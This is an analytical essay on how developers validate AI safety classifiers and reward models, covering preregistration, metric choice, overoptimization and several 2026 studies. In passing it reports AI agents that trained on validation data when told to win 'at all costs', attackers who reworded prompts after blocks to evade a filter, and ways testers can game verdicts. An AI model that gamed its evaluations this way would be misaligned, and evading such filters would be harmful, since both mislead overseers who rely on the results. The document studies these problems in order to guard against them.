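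The language models in this study were small, with at most 142 million parameters, and the random search did not use one result to guide the next attempt. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a more adaptive search, in which AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude developed models for eight tasks, including a reward model trained on human preferences. In each of up to several hundred rounds, an agent edited the training code, trained a model, and used its score on a validation set to decide what to try next. The validation scores stayed close to those on a hidden holdout set in all eight tasks.

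Bertran and colleagues think this happens because successful strategies are simple. They had one agent summarize a strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation set. At 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had set a new record, the second agent's model came within 5% of that record or beat it. A message that short cannot carry much information about the quirks of thousands of validation examples. In Russo and Zou's terms, the choice of strategy depended little on noise. The agents also did at least as well when told only whether each model had beaten the previous best, not its score. So the custodian of a sealed test set may be able to reveal very little without slowing development much.

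The result changed when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks, they also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. Agents often trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Fresh agents working from short summaries could not reproduce these gains. Checking for this failure flagged all 38 checkpoints, but also wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

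This experiment changed both the instructions and the access to data, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But a company that validates its own classifier may well have both the data and a strong wish to pass. Direct access to the data can make a benchmark score meaningless. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately overfitted GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to a public collection of language tests. GPT-2 scored 96.2% on one of them, a broad knowledge exam, while the best model on the official leaderboard had scored 80.9%.

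### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

A developer can also gain from reuse without overfitting any single model by testing many models and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found developers doing this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns these votes into scores using the same type of formula used to train reward models. AI companies and journalists often cite its rankings.

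The Arena let companies test unreleased models and published scores only for those the companies then released. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

To see how much a second attempt could help, the team submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The team also simulated more attempts but reports the gain inconsistently in its paper, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another.

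The Arena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said their rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many models as the system had room for. They called the simulation's numbers arbitrary because the gain depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which Singh and colleagues chose themselves. The operators estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. They also said the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

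The operators are right that chance could explain a 17-point difference between identical models, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that chance. If every score were as uncertain as those two, the best of 27 identical copies would exceed its true score by about 22 points on average, by a normal approximation. The operators' point about new votes is stronger, because votes cast after the company has chosen work like a fresh test set, and the lucky part of the score fades. Any advantage that remains is real, in that the company did pick a model the Arena's visitors prefer.

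Readers still don't know how many models a company tried. The programmer Simon Willison criticized an earlier reply from the Arena for not addressing this issue. He argued that the policy encourages companies to game the system and hides how well their other models did. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three models per company at a time. LMArena offered a smaller change. If a company tests more than 10 models in parallel, the Arena will label the released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes.

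A safety classifier gets no such stream of new votes. After choosing the best of several classifiers, the developer would have to collect and label new prompts to retest it before deployment. Otherwise, a weak classifier that passed by luck could be put into use.

### Preregistration workshops

Few machine-learning researchers had tried preregistration by the end of the 2010s. McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, called such advance checks "utterly absent" from their field. They doubted that researchers could simply copy the practice from epidemiology, because building a model involves so much exploration. They suggested releasing new data regularly and changing the official split between training and test data instead.

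To get around the same objection, Bell and Kampman proposed that researchers who cannot predict which settings will work best could register how they will search for them. Preregistering the validation of a safety classifier is easier still, because the search is over by the time the final test begins.

Organizers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021 and presented them as "an alternative publication model". Hofman and colleagues describe this model as registered reports under another name. The format should appeal to researchers whose experiments need expensive computing, because reviewers can point out flaws before anyone pays for a run. But it requires teams of qualified reviewers, who are hard to find.

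The workshops seem to have had little influence on ordinary practice. In their December 2023 account, Hofman and colleagues mention no such workshops after 2021, and in 2026 Gringras still found almost no preregistration in AI safety evaluation. The fact that papers were accepted before their results were known also doesn't show that the finished papers were more reliable. To show that, researchers would have to compare them with similar papers that went through ordinary review, as has been done in psychology.

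### A protocol in two phases

Hofman and colleagues designed a lighter procedure that needs no reviewers. A researcher fills in one form before training any model and a second before opening the test set. Using two forms lets the researcher decide early what would count as success while leaving the choice of model open.

The table applies the forms to the running example. The entries are invented.

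| Form | Item | Entry for the safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A | Research question | Can this classifier screen prompts for the chatbot? |
| A | Outcome to predict | Harmful or harmless, by majority vote of three named annotators |
| A | Inputs | The text of the prompt |
| A | Training data | 50,000 labeled prompts, with a tenth held back for validation |
| A | Test data | 400 harmful and 20,000 harmless prompts, all new |
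| A | Filters and changes to the data | Remove exact duplicates |
| A | Metrics and threshold | Pooled recall and false-positive rate, at the lowest threshold that flags at most 0.4% of harmless validation prompts |
| A | Comparison | The classifier now in use |
| B | Type of model | A small language model with a scoring layer |
| B | Training details | Settings, random seed and computing budget |
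| B | Earlier access to the test data | None |
| B | Secondary analyses | Recall in each category of harm |
| B | Changes to form A | Two sources of mislabeled training prompts removed |

Both forms have space for anything else the researcher wants to fix in advance. Form A has no item for the success criterion, so a developer should enter the required 95% recall and 0.5% false-positive rate in that space. Form A can contain a rule for setting the threshold, as in the table, and form B can contain the number that the rule produced.

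Before completing form A, researchers may look at the data to find missing values or check each variable's range. They cannot yet examine how the inputs relate to the outcome, since that could tempt them to pick an outcome that is easy to predict. Between the two forms, they can train and compare as many models as they like.

They can also revise answers from form A if they record the changes on form B. These revisions cannot be based on test results, which nobody has seen yet, but they can still make the problem easier. For example, a developer who learns from the validation set that the classifier handles cyber abuse badly could remove that category before the test, though readers would at least see the change on form B.

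Hofman and colleagues expect the protocol to help less where an outside benchmark already defines the problem, or where a deployed system receives new data every day that will reveal overfitting anyway. The second exception doesn't fit safety classifiers well, because a developer may not learn that the classifier missed a harmful prompt unless somebody also checks a sample of the prompts it let through.

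### Six doctoral students

Hofman and colleagues tried out the protocol with six doctoral students who did research in machine learning. In 90-minute video sessions, each student used survey answers from American high-school seniors to predict signs of depression. The survey had 12 possible outcomes, such as how often a student felt that life was meaningless, and 24 possible predictors, such as hours of television. The researchers sent out the data beforehand with the outcomes shuffled, so the doctoral students could get to know the variables without learning which ones predicted depression.

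The first form gave the most trouble. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to particular variables or ways of transforming the data before training. One student wanted to register two versions of the problem, predicting either a category or a number, which would have let the student choose between them later. Another registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average, later preferred the most common answer, but kept to the average because of the plan.

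The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test result were worse than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan or look for the cause without reporting a new score. The other three said they would go back to the test data, for example by shrinking the model or changing its settings and testing again. Unless they reported those extra attempts in full, their final scores would be too optimistic. Two of these three also thought they should be able to keep updating the registration, although the researchers had explained its purpose at the start.

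A study of six people can show that such misunderstandings occur among trained researchers and which questions on a form need clearer wording, but not how common the problem is. Even if the six had been a random sample, three out of six would be compatible with a rate anywhere from 12% to 88% among similar researchers, and they were volunteers from one university. The study had no comparison group without the forms, so it cannot measure whether the protocol reduced overfitting. The question about a bad result was hypothetical, and having no product to launch may have made it easier for the students to promise restraint. They also had researchers at hand to remind them of the rules.

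All but one of the students saw benefits in the protocol, and four mentioned that it would discourage the machine-learning equivalent of p-hacking. Some also noticed that a researcher could easily evade it, for example by registering a plan and then using different test data. One suggested software that logs and timestamps each step of data preparation and training. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica, one of the study's authors, accepts the criticism and calls the protocol "still an honor system". She hopes researchers will use it to guard against their own unintentional overfitting, and warns readers not to treat registration as proof that a result is sound.

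## Choices left open in current validations of classifiers and reward models

Hofman and colleagues' forms have a space for the metric but don't restrict which one researchers choose. For a safety proxy, that choice can reverse the validation's conclusion, and some popular metrics measure performance under conditions in which nobody would use the proxy.

### Averages over thresholds nobody will use

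Researchers often summarize a classifier by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. AUROC is convenient because researchers don't have to pick a threshold, but a deployed classifier has one, usually at the far left of the curve, where false positives are rare.

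The running example allows a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%, and that part of the ROC curve contributes at most half a percentage point to the AUROC. A classifier that caught nothing at false-positive rates up to 0.5% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 99.5% but be useless to the developer.

More realistic classifiers have the same problem. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 98%. The classifier then catches 90% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%, 63% at 0.5% and 43% at 0.1%. To catch 95% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it would need an AUROC of about 99.86%.

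A second classifier scores 90% of harmful prompts above every harmless one but scores the other 10% no differently from harmless prompts. Its AUROC is lower, at 95%, yet it catches 90% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A tester who ranked the two by AUROC would choose the first classifier, which misses nearly four times as many harmful prompts at that false-positive rate.

Anthropic researchers built a detector for "sleeper agents", which are language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in their input. The detector had an AUROC of around 99%. It caught 97% of cases at a false-positive rate of 5% and 89% at 1%, but only 26% at 0.1%.

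Low false-positive rates matter because harmful use is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones, and a classifier with 95% recall catches 95 of them. It also raises about 5,000 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, or 1,000 at 0.1%. A plan should therefore name the false-positive rate at which the tester will measure recall, and include enough harmless prompts to measure that rate. To claim a rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs 2,995 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

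### What the rates cover

A system may contain several classifiers. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a first stage that uses little compute, screens every exchange, and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate second stage. The system can tolerate more false positives from the first stage because it escalates flagged exchanges instead of refusing them.

Suppose the first stage of a two-stage classifier catches 98% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The second stage catches 97% of the harmful exchanges that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Together they have a recall of 95.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A careless or motivated tester could report the first stage's recall alongside the whole system's false-positive rate. This would overstate performance, because neither stage nor the whole system achieves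 98% recall with a 0.1% false-positive rate.

The tester also has to decide whether to credit the classifier when the chatbot would have refused a harmful request anyway. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise testers to score the user's request separately from the model's answer, and to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts. (They work for Scale AI, which sells such testing.) In the running example, the classifier misses 24 of 400 harmful prompts. If the chatbot refuses 10 of those 24, only 14 succeed, and the system as a whole stops 96.5% of the harmful prompts.

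Both figures are useful, but the second depends heavily on the chatbot. Oathout and colleagues found that the leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts, while the two best closed models each did so on under 1%. A system using either closed model could therefore pass even if the classifier in front of it barely worked.

A validation can also leave open which traffic the classifier runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Any recall that Anthropic measured elsewhere would not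 have applied to these exchanges. A plan should list the products and channels that its claim covers, and the tester should send some test prompts through each of them as deployed.

Recall on a fixed list of prompts doesn't account for people who reword a request after it fails. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, call existing safeguard evaluations "a patchwork of evidence" that is often hard to connect to real decisions. In their example, a hypothetical developer has testers attack the safeguards, estimates how much effort an evasion takes, and uses the estimate in a model of the risk that the assistant adds. The developer could still tune the result, for instance by hiring weaker testers or giving them less time, so a plan would have to specify the testers' skills, tools and hours.

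### A classifier checked against another classifier

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Anthropic has its model Claude review its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and the reasons for its assessment. The review takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in the model's working memory.

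At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not recall on the target constraint. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them along with 100 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 900, or 702. Its true recall could be as low as 60.2%, if the 702 include all 100 harmless conversations and it flags none of the 200 harmful ones that the stronger classifier missed, or as high as 90.2%, if the 702 are all harmful and it also flags the other 200. The false-positive rate is uncertain too, because any harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags counts as a false positive.

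Training may have made the two classifiers' mistakes more alike. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes how a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments to train Claude, and how later training rewarded Claude partly for giving priorities close to the stronger model's. If Claude picked up a blind spot from the stronger model and the reference classifier shares it, the published figures would not reveal it.

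Anthropic has other evidence that self-assessment works. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so it does more than copy the company's existing tools. They also present the assessment as preliminary and state what they compared it with. To estimate recall on the target constraint, experts would have to label a sample of conversations, including some that neither classifier flagged. This takes a lot of reading, because if one in 10,000 of those unflagged conversations is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains one on average.

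The verdict in the study also depends on which conversations are counted. A developer who required a score of 90% could pass self-assessment on high-priority conversations but fail it on the full set of potentially harmful ones. Someone also has to decide which conversations are high-priority, and a narrower definition might raise the score.

The plan must also say whether self-assessment will be used as a monitor or a filter, because it could pass as one and fail as the other. According to 凤凰网, the company uses it to monitor conversations afterwards, grouping each day's flags by customer so that investigators can look at accounts with several serious ones. When researchers tried using it to block requests immediately, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could learn from a block which wording to change. The 1% false-positive rate is also more tolerable in a monitor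 than in a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, a tenth of that rate.

### Three tests of a reward model

A tester can check a reward model in three ways. The test that takes the least compute uses pairs of answers and measures how often the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. A best-of-n test has a language model write n answers to each prompt, keeps the answer the reward model scores highest, and asks independent judges how good it is. The test that takes the most compute trains a language model against the reward model by reinforcement learning and then judges the trained model's answers.

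The three tests are sensitive to different faults. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly except that it gives its top score to one rare kind of bad answer, which the language model writes once in 1,000 attempts. A random pair of the language model's answers contains exactly one such answer about 0.2% of the time, so accuracy on pairs is 99.8%. Best-of-n picks a bad answer for 0.4% of prompts when n = 4, 6% when n = 64, and 63% when n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning could do worse still, because it would train the language model to write such answers more often.

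Pair accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two scores, which matters in reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model extremely slowly if it gives that language model's usual answers nearly equal scores. The same reward model may give another language model's answers clearly different scores, so a test result from one language model may not hold for another.

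Malik and colleagues designed *RewardBench 2* with the later uses of reward models in mind. Most of its items offer one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing scores 25% and the test is harder than choosing between two answers. The scores predicted best-of-n results well, but did not always predict the results of reinforcement learning. A benchmark score is therefore reasonable evidence for a developer who will only use the reward model to pick the best of a few answers, but weaker evidence for one who will train against it.

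Safety is also only one of the benchmark's six domains, so a reward model's average score can rise while its safety score falls if its mathematics score improves enough. If a reward model stands in for a safety requirement, the plan should make a safety measure the primary outcome and the overall average a secondary one.

### How hard the developer will optimize

With best-of-n, a larger n puts more pressure on the reward model. Researchers measure that pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers have moved from those the language model would ordinarily give:

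KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here log is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from ranking the language model's possible answers to a prompt by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank u of one random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, so its density is 1. The best of n answers tends to rank higher, with density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the selected answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. If several answers can have the same score, the formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence.

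Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this measure in their experiments on overoptimization, which they published as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold-standard reward model stood in for human judges, who would have cost too much, and also supplied the labels for the smaller reward models that they optimized against. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward from best-of-n roughly followed

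gain = αd − βd²

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. For reinforcement learning they fitted a different curve, d(α − β log d).

The formula shows how a verdict can depend on n. Take two invented reward models, A with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and B with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1:

| n | KL divergence | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
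| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

A is better at n = 4, the two are almost equal at n = 16, and B is clearly better at n = 1,000, where A has passed its peak. A tester who prefers A can choose a small n and report the result truthfully.

Gao and colleagues used language models that are small by current standards, and their judge was itself a reward model. Developers should therefore measure the effect on their own systems, at the optimization pressure they intend to use, rather than borrow the paper's values of α and β.

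A plan must specify how hard the developer will optimize against the reward model. For best-of-n, it must state n and the language model that writes the answers. For reinforcement learning, it must state the starting model, the training method, any limit on KL divergence, the number of training steps and the rule for stopping. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so a KL limit from one method does not carry over to the other. If the developer later trains for longer or raises n, the earlier validation no longer covers the system.

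If a developer saves the model every few hundred steps and releases the version that judges rate highest, they should measure that version again on new prompts.

### How often testers state criteria beforehand

Public records contain very few criteria that testers stated in advance, although they may omit some. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined reports on 5,816 AI models and 635 benchmarks into one database with more than 100,000 results. The database's preregistration field was empty for every benchmark, according to a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors support projects.

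Zero out of 635 would put the true rate of preregistration below 0.5% with 95% confidence if the database captured every preregistration, but it probably doesn't. Software using a language model fills in the benchmark records automatically from online catalogs, shared repositories and papers, and the median benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation fields complete. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left pre-run commitments to outside preregistration systems and included only items likely to appear in published documents. The field also describes the benchmark rather than any particular test that uses it, so a company could preregister a classifier's validation on an old benchmark without changing that benchmark's record.

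A blank field in the database may only mean that something went unreported. When a developer and an outside tester had both reported results, the outside testers filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to reproduce them and the developers 0.0%. These fields cover settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, so the developers must have used settings they didn't report. An empty preregistration field likewise means only that no registration was found, and one may still have existed. Gringras's similar observation about AI safety evaluation does support a low figure. A better check would take registered AI studies and count how many the software detects.

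Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government-backed testing program, asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. The same Manifund request covers all 29 case studies from the program's 2025 and 2026 rounds and reports that a reader could recover the decision rule in three. Only one stated an explicit numerical threshold.

The author has a commercial interest in a low count. The author's company, Falsify OÜ, develops software that timestamps evaluation criteria and was discussing paid pilots worth €3,000 to €7,500 each. The request is for up to $25,000. The author corrected an overstatement about the one numerical threshold. Others can check the count because the author published the method and a record for each document, but the author alone decided what counted as recoverable.

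The case studies may also understate what testers did. An assurance firm told the author that its assessment plans fix the criteria before testing. If so, its clients may know the pass mark even though readers of the published summary do not. When a case study states its threshold, readers can't tell when the tester chose it, so testers may have chosen even the three recoverable rules after seeing the results.

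The request contains a small example of a changed criterion. The author promised to stop seeking money for the project unless it met an external test by December 1, 2026, then moved the deadline to February 1, 2027 and added other ways to pass, including a single paid engagement. The author published the change as a correction, so readers can judge it.

### Company goals and release conditions

Some AI companies publish safety goals in advance, which resemble a preregistration if the companies specify what will count as success. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Anthropic documents its own goals unusually well. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap includes target dates and a list of changes, and its *Previous goals* keeps the earlier wording of each goal, much as a trial registry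 does.

One of those goals concerned tests of the company's classifiers. On February 19, 2026, the company said it would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method was meant to match or exceed everyone in the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. The stated test was a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

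In October, Anthropic declared the goal complete, nearly three months before its target date. An automated system had beaten the best human submission on 23 of the 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, and tied it on the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

This strong result would probably pass under most reasonable definitions, but the February goal did not specify comparing the best submissions on each question. The company could have counted distinct jailbreaks, which would measure the participants' collective ability more directly. The reported comparison also covered only biological weapons classifiers, while the goal included chemical weapons. The 24 combinations reuse the same eight questions, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate questions would.

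Anthropic also changed other goals. It postponed the first phase of a security project from May 15 to September 30, saying that it had moved the staff to more urgent work. It retired a goal about checking its training data and testing its models' alignment, saying that one planned check had found nothing new and another had been less extensive than intended. Both decisions may have been sensible. Outsiders can examine the changes because the company kept the old versions and gave reasons. Goldacre and colleagues could not do the same for many clinical trials.

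Anthropic's (2023) history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more capable models, contains similar disclosures. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced some specified test tasks, and run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Again, the company itself assessed its deviations, and it judged the risk from each to be minimal. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

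Neither the goals nor the policy history gives a numerical pass mark for a classifier. The roadmap promises safeguards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" without naming a metric, and says the company cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers because they adapt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 likewise describes "a wider safety margin" for its cyber classifiers, and its summary compares their false positives with those of earlier models but gives no rates. Anthropic may have a private pass mark, since it removes sensitive details from the public roadmap and gives the full version to its employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

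The clearest case of a classifier affecting a release came in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The quoted statement gives no number for that standard.

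The pause is evidence that a bad result can stop a product, as a safety validation should. But when the company resumes general releases, outsiders will not be able to tell from this statement whether the classifiers improved or the company lowered its standard. Anthropic has a reasonable motive to keep some details private, because exact figures for each kind of attack could show attackers where to try. It could instead give the pass mark in advance to outside evaluators, who could later confirm whether the release met it. Johnson reports that the company has already given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, and they could fill this role. The company could also publish a hash lock, a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan that does not reveal its contents.

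### What a complete plan must fix

The list below collects the choices that changed a verdict in this section and earlier ones. A developer may use a rule instead of a number, provided the rule leaves nothing to decide after the results are known.

| Item | Safety classifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The harm in question, and whether the classifier will block or only monitor | The behavior wanted, and whether the developer will select answers or train on the scores |
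| Exact system | Version and instructions for every stage, and the chatbot behind them | Versions of the reward model and of the language model whose answers it will score |
| Coverage | Products, languages, channels and categories of harm | Sources of prompts, with safety separate from other domains |
| Reference standard | Experts' labels for the target constraint, made without seeing the classifier's output | Judges who played no part in training the reward model |
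| Primary metric | Recall at a stated false-positive rate, for the whole system, with the method of averaging | Rate of harmful answers after selection or training, with pair accuracy as a secondary measure |
| Operating point | The threshold, or the rule that sets it | n for best-of-n, or the training method, KL limit, number of steps and stopping rule |
| Sample | Numbers of harmful and harmless cases, and when to stop collecting | Numbers of prompts, answers per prompt and training runs |
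| Success criterion | Minimum recall and maximum false-positive rate, with the confidence required | Maximum rate of harmful answers and minimum usefulness, with the confidence required |
| Attacks | The attackers' skills, tools, time and number of attempts | A search for answers that score highly but that the judges reject |
| Deviations | Who may approve a change without seeing the classifier's results | Who may approve a change without seeing the judges' scores |

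## Safety-signal studies that froze their analyses in 2026

In 2026 several researchers froze their analysis plans before testing a safety proxy. Most studied classifiers or probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input instead of its text. Their papers describe changes to the plans in unusual detail, but outsiders can seldom confirm when the researchers wrote the plans.

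### A drift monitor and a fifth of its plan

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a way to notice that a safety classifier's inputs have changed. The monitor compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. Leong committed the design to a code repository before running it, then carried out only part of it:

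| Part of the plan | Planned | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 3,600 combinations of settings | 800 |
| Test with weak shifts | 500 normal and 100 shifted streams | 50 and 20 |
| Test on mixed traffic | At least 5,000 prompts | 3,768 |
| Samples per setting in another follow-up | 100 | 20 |

Leong also replaced one of the four classifiers because of access problems and, in some follow-ups, used simpler statistical tests than the plan specified. Leong labels the follow-up experiments exploratory because their samples were much smaller than planned. That label seems right, since a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 samples and 22 points with 20.

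In the main experiment, the monitor detected the change and raised no false alarm on a matching unchanged stream in 694 of 800 cases (86.8%). After seeing these results, Leong chose eight comparisons to highlight. Seven remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, but the correction doesn't account for the comparisons left out.

Freezing the plan did not remove faults in the design. The "changed" prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so the experiment measured an artificial change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. For one of the five kinds of change, the software cut off long texts, so the classifiers saw only harmless padding in 200 of 300 examples. Leong discloses both problems, along with 19 corrections to the paper's previous version. A reviewer who read the plan beforehand, as in a registered report, might have caught the first problem.

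### A robot monitor whose forecast failed

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, studied AI models that judge from images whether a robot arm has completed its task. Developers can use these judgments as a reward in training, so the models play much the same role as a reward model. The team wrote its original plans from October 2 to 6, 2026. It calls them preregistered but explains that they were local files and that it used no public registry. Some of the files had only a date, and the later ones had a hash lock.

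In one plan, the team predicted which types of failure would get past each judge during training, based on how often that judge wrongly accepted each type in a fixed set of images. To pass, the forecast had to come closer to the observed mix of failures than two simpler forecasts did. The forecast failed, with an average error (measured by KL divergence) of 0.383, compared with 0.342 for one of the simpler forecasts.

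One of the eight settings caused the forecast to fail. In that setting, the judge had accepted no failures in the fixed images but accepted many during training. Without that setting, the errors would have been 0.311 and 0.360, and the forecast would have beaten both alternatives. A tester with no written criterion could easily have called the setting an outlier. The team reports the calculation that excludes it but keeps the failed verdict. A registered rule for repairing the judges' errors, with stricter thresholds or a second camera view, also failed.

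The paper's main result came from a later experiment, in which training only on successes confirmed by a simulator raised the robot's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The judge stayed the same throughout. Among failures in which the robot was still holding the object above its target, the judge wrongly accepted 31.1% before the robot was trained and 50.0% afterward, because the remaining failures were harder to see. These failures also became much rarer, so undetected ones fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts.

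The team designed this experiment after seeing earlier results and reused some random seeds, so it does not present the finding as independent confirmation. Still, the result gives developers a reason to validate a reward model again on the trained system's outputs.

### A threshold that missed its target

Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, tested a small model that answers set questions about business records, including invoices and security alerts. A company could accept the model's confident answers and pass the others to a stronger judge. Under the plan frozen on September 26, 2026, Nandakishore would use half of the test cases to choose, from a list, the lowest confidence threshold at which at most 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, then apply it to the other half.

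On the first half, 59 of 644 accepted answers were wrong (9.2%). On the second, 94 of 672 were wrong (14.0%), so the threshold missed its target. It missed again, at 10.3%, with a version of the model that Nandakishore had trained independently. ("Wrong" here means that the answer differed from another AI model's label, which may itself be mistaken.)

A different method of adjusting the confidence scores, with a slightly higher threshold, would have given a 10.0% error on the second half. Nandakishore writes that without preregistration, changes like this would have been "silently 'fixed'" and the paper would have reported only successes.

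The registered rule could not guarantee the target because it used the same cases to adjust the confidence scores and choose the threshold, and it left no margin for sampling error. The upper confidence limit on the first half's error was already 11.6%. The fixed sequence testing described earlier includes such a margin.

Two clauses of the plan also conflicted. One let Nandakishore check the model's published accuracy before the freeze, because this check involved no choices based on the data. The other, which took priority, barred access to all test data until every choice was final. Nandakishore ran the check more than three hours before the freeze and set the pass mark, a difference of at most 0.02 from the published figures, after seeing the result. The paper calls this part retrospective and records the timing as a failed check.

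### Probes and guard models

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) has the largest set of registered predictions. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the rate again after an update to the underlying language model. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No probe's AUROC in this comparison changed by more than 0.0058, so a tester who looked only at AUROC would have missed the problem.

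Shire and Kim list 137 registry entries, 107 of them predictions, and report the failures. They registered a formula for estimating how much the false-positive rate would change. Its estimates were within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, but in only 17 of the 22 where the rate actually changed. They say they registered the predictions for the 63 cases before any of the scores used to test them existed. They also predicted that two methods of realigning a probe with the updated model would usually leave the rate far from its target, but one worked better than predicted. The worst-case figure of 15.12% was not a registered prediction, and they label it descriptive.

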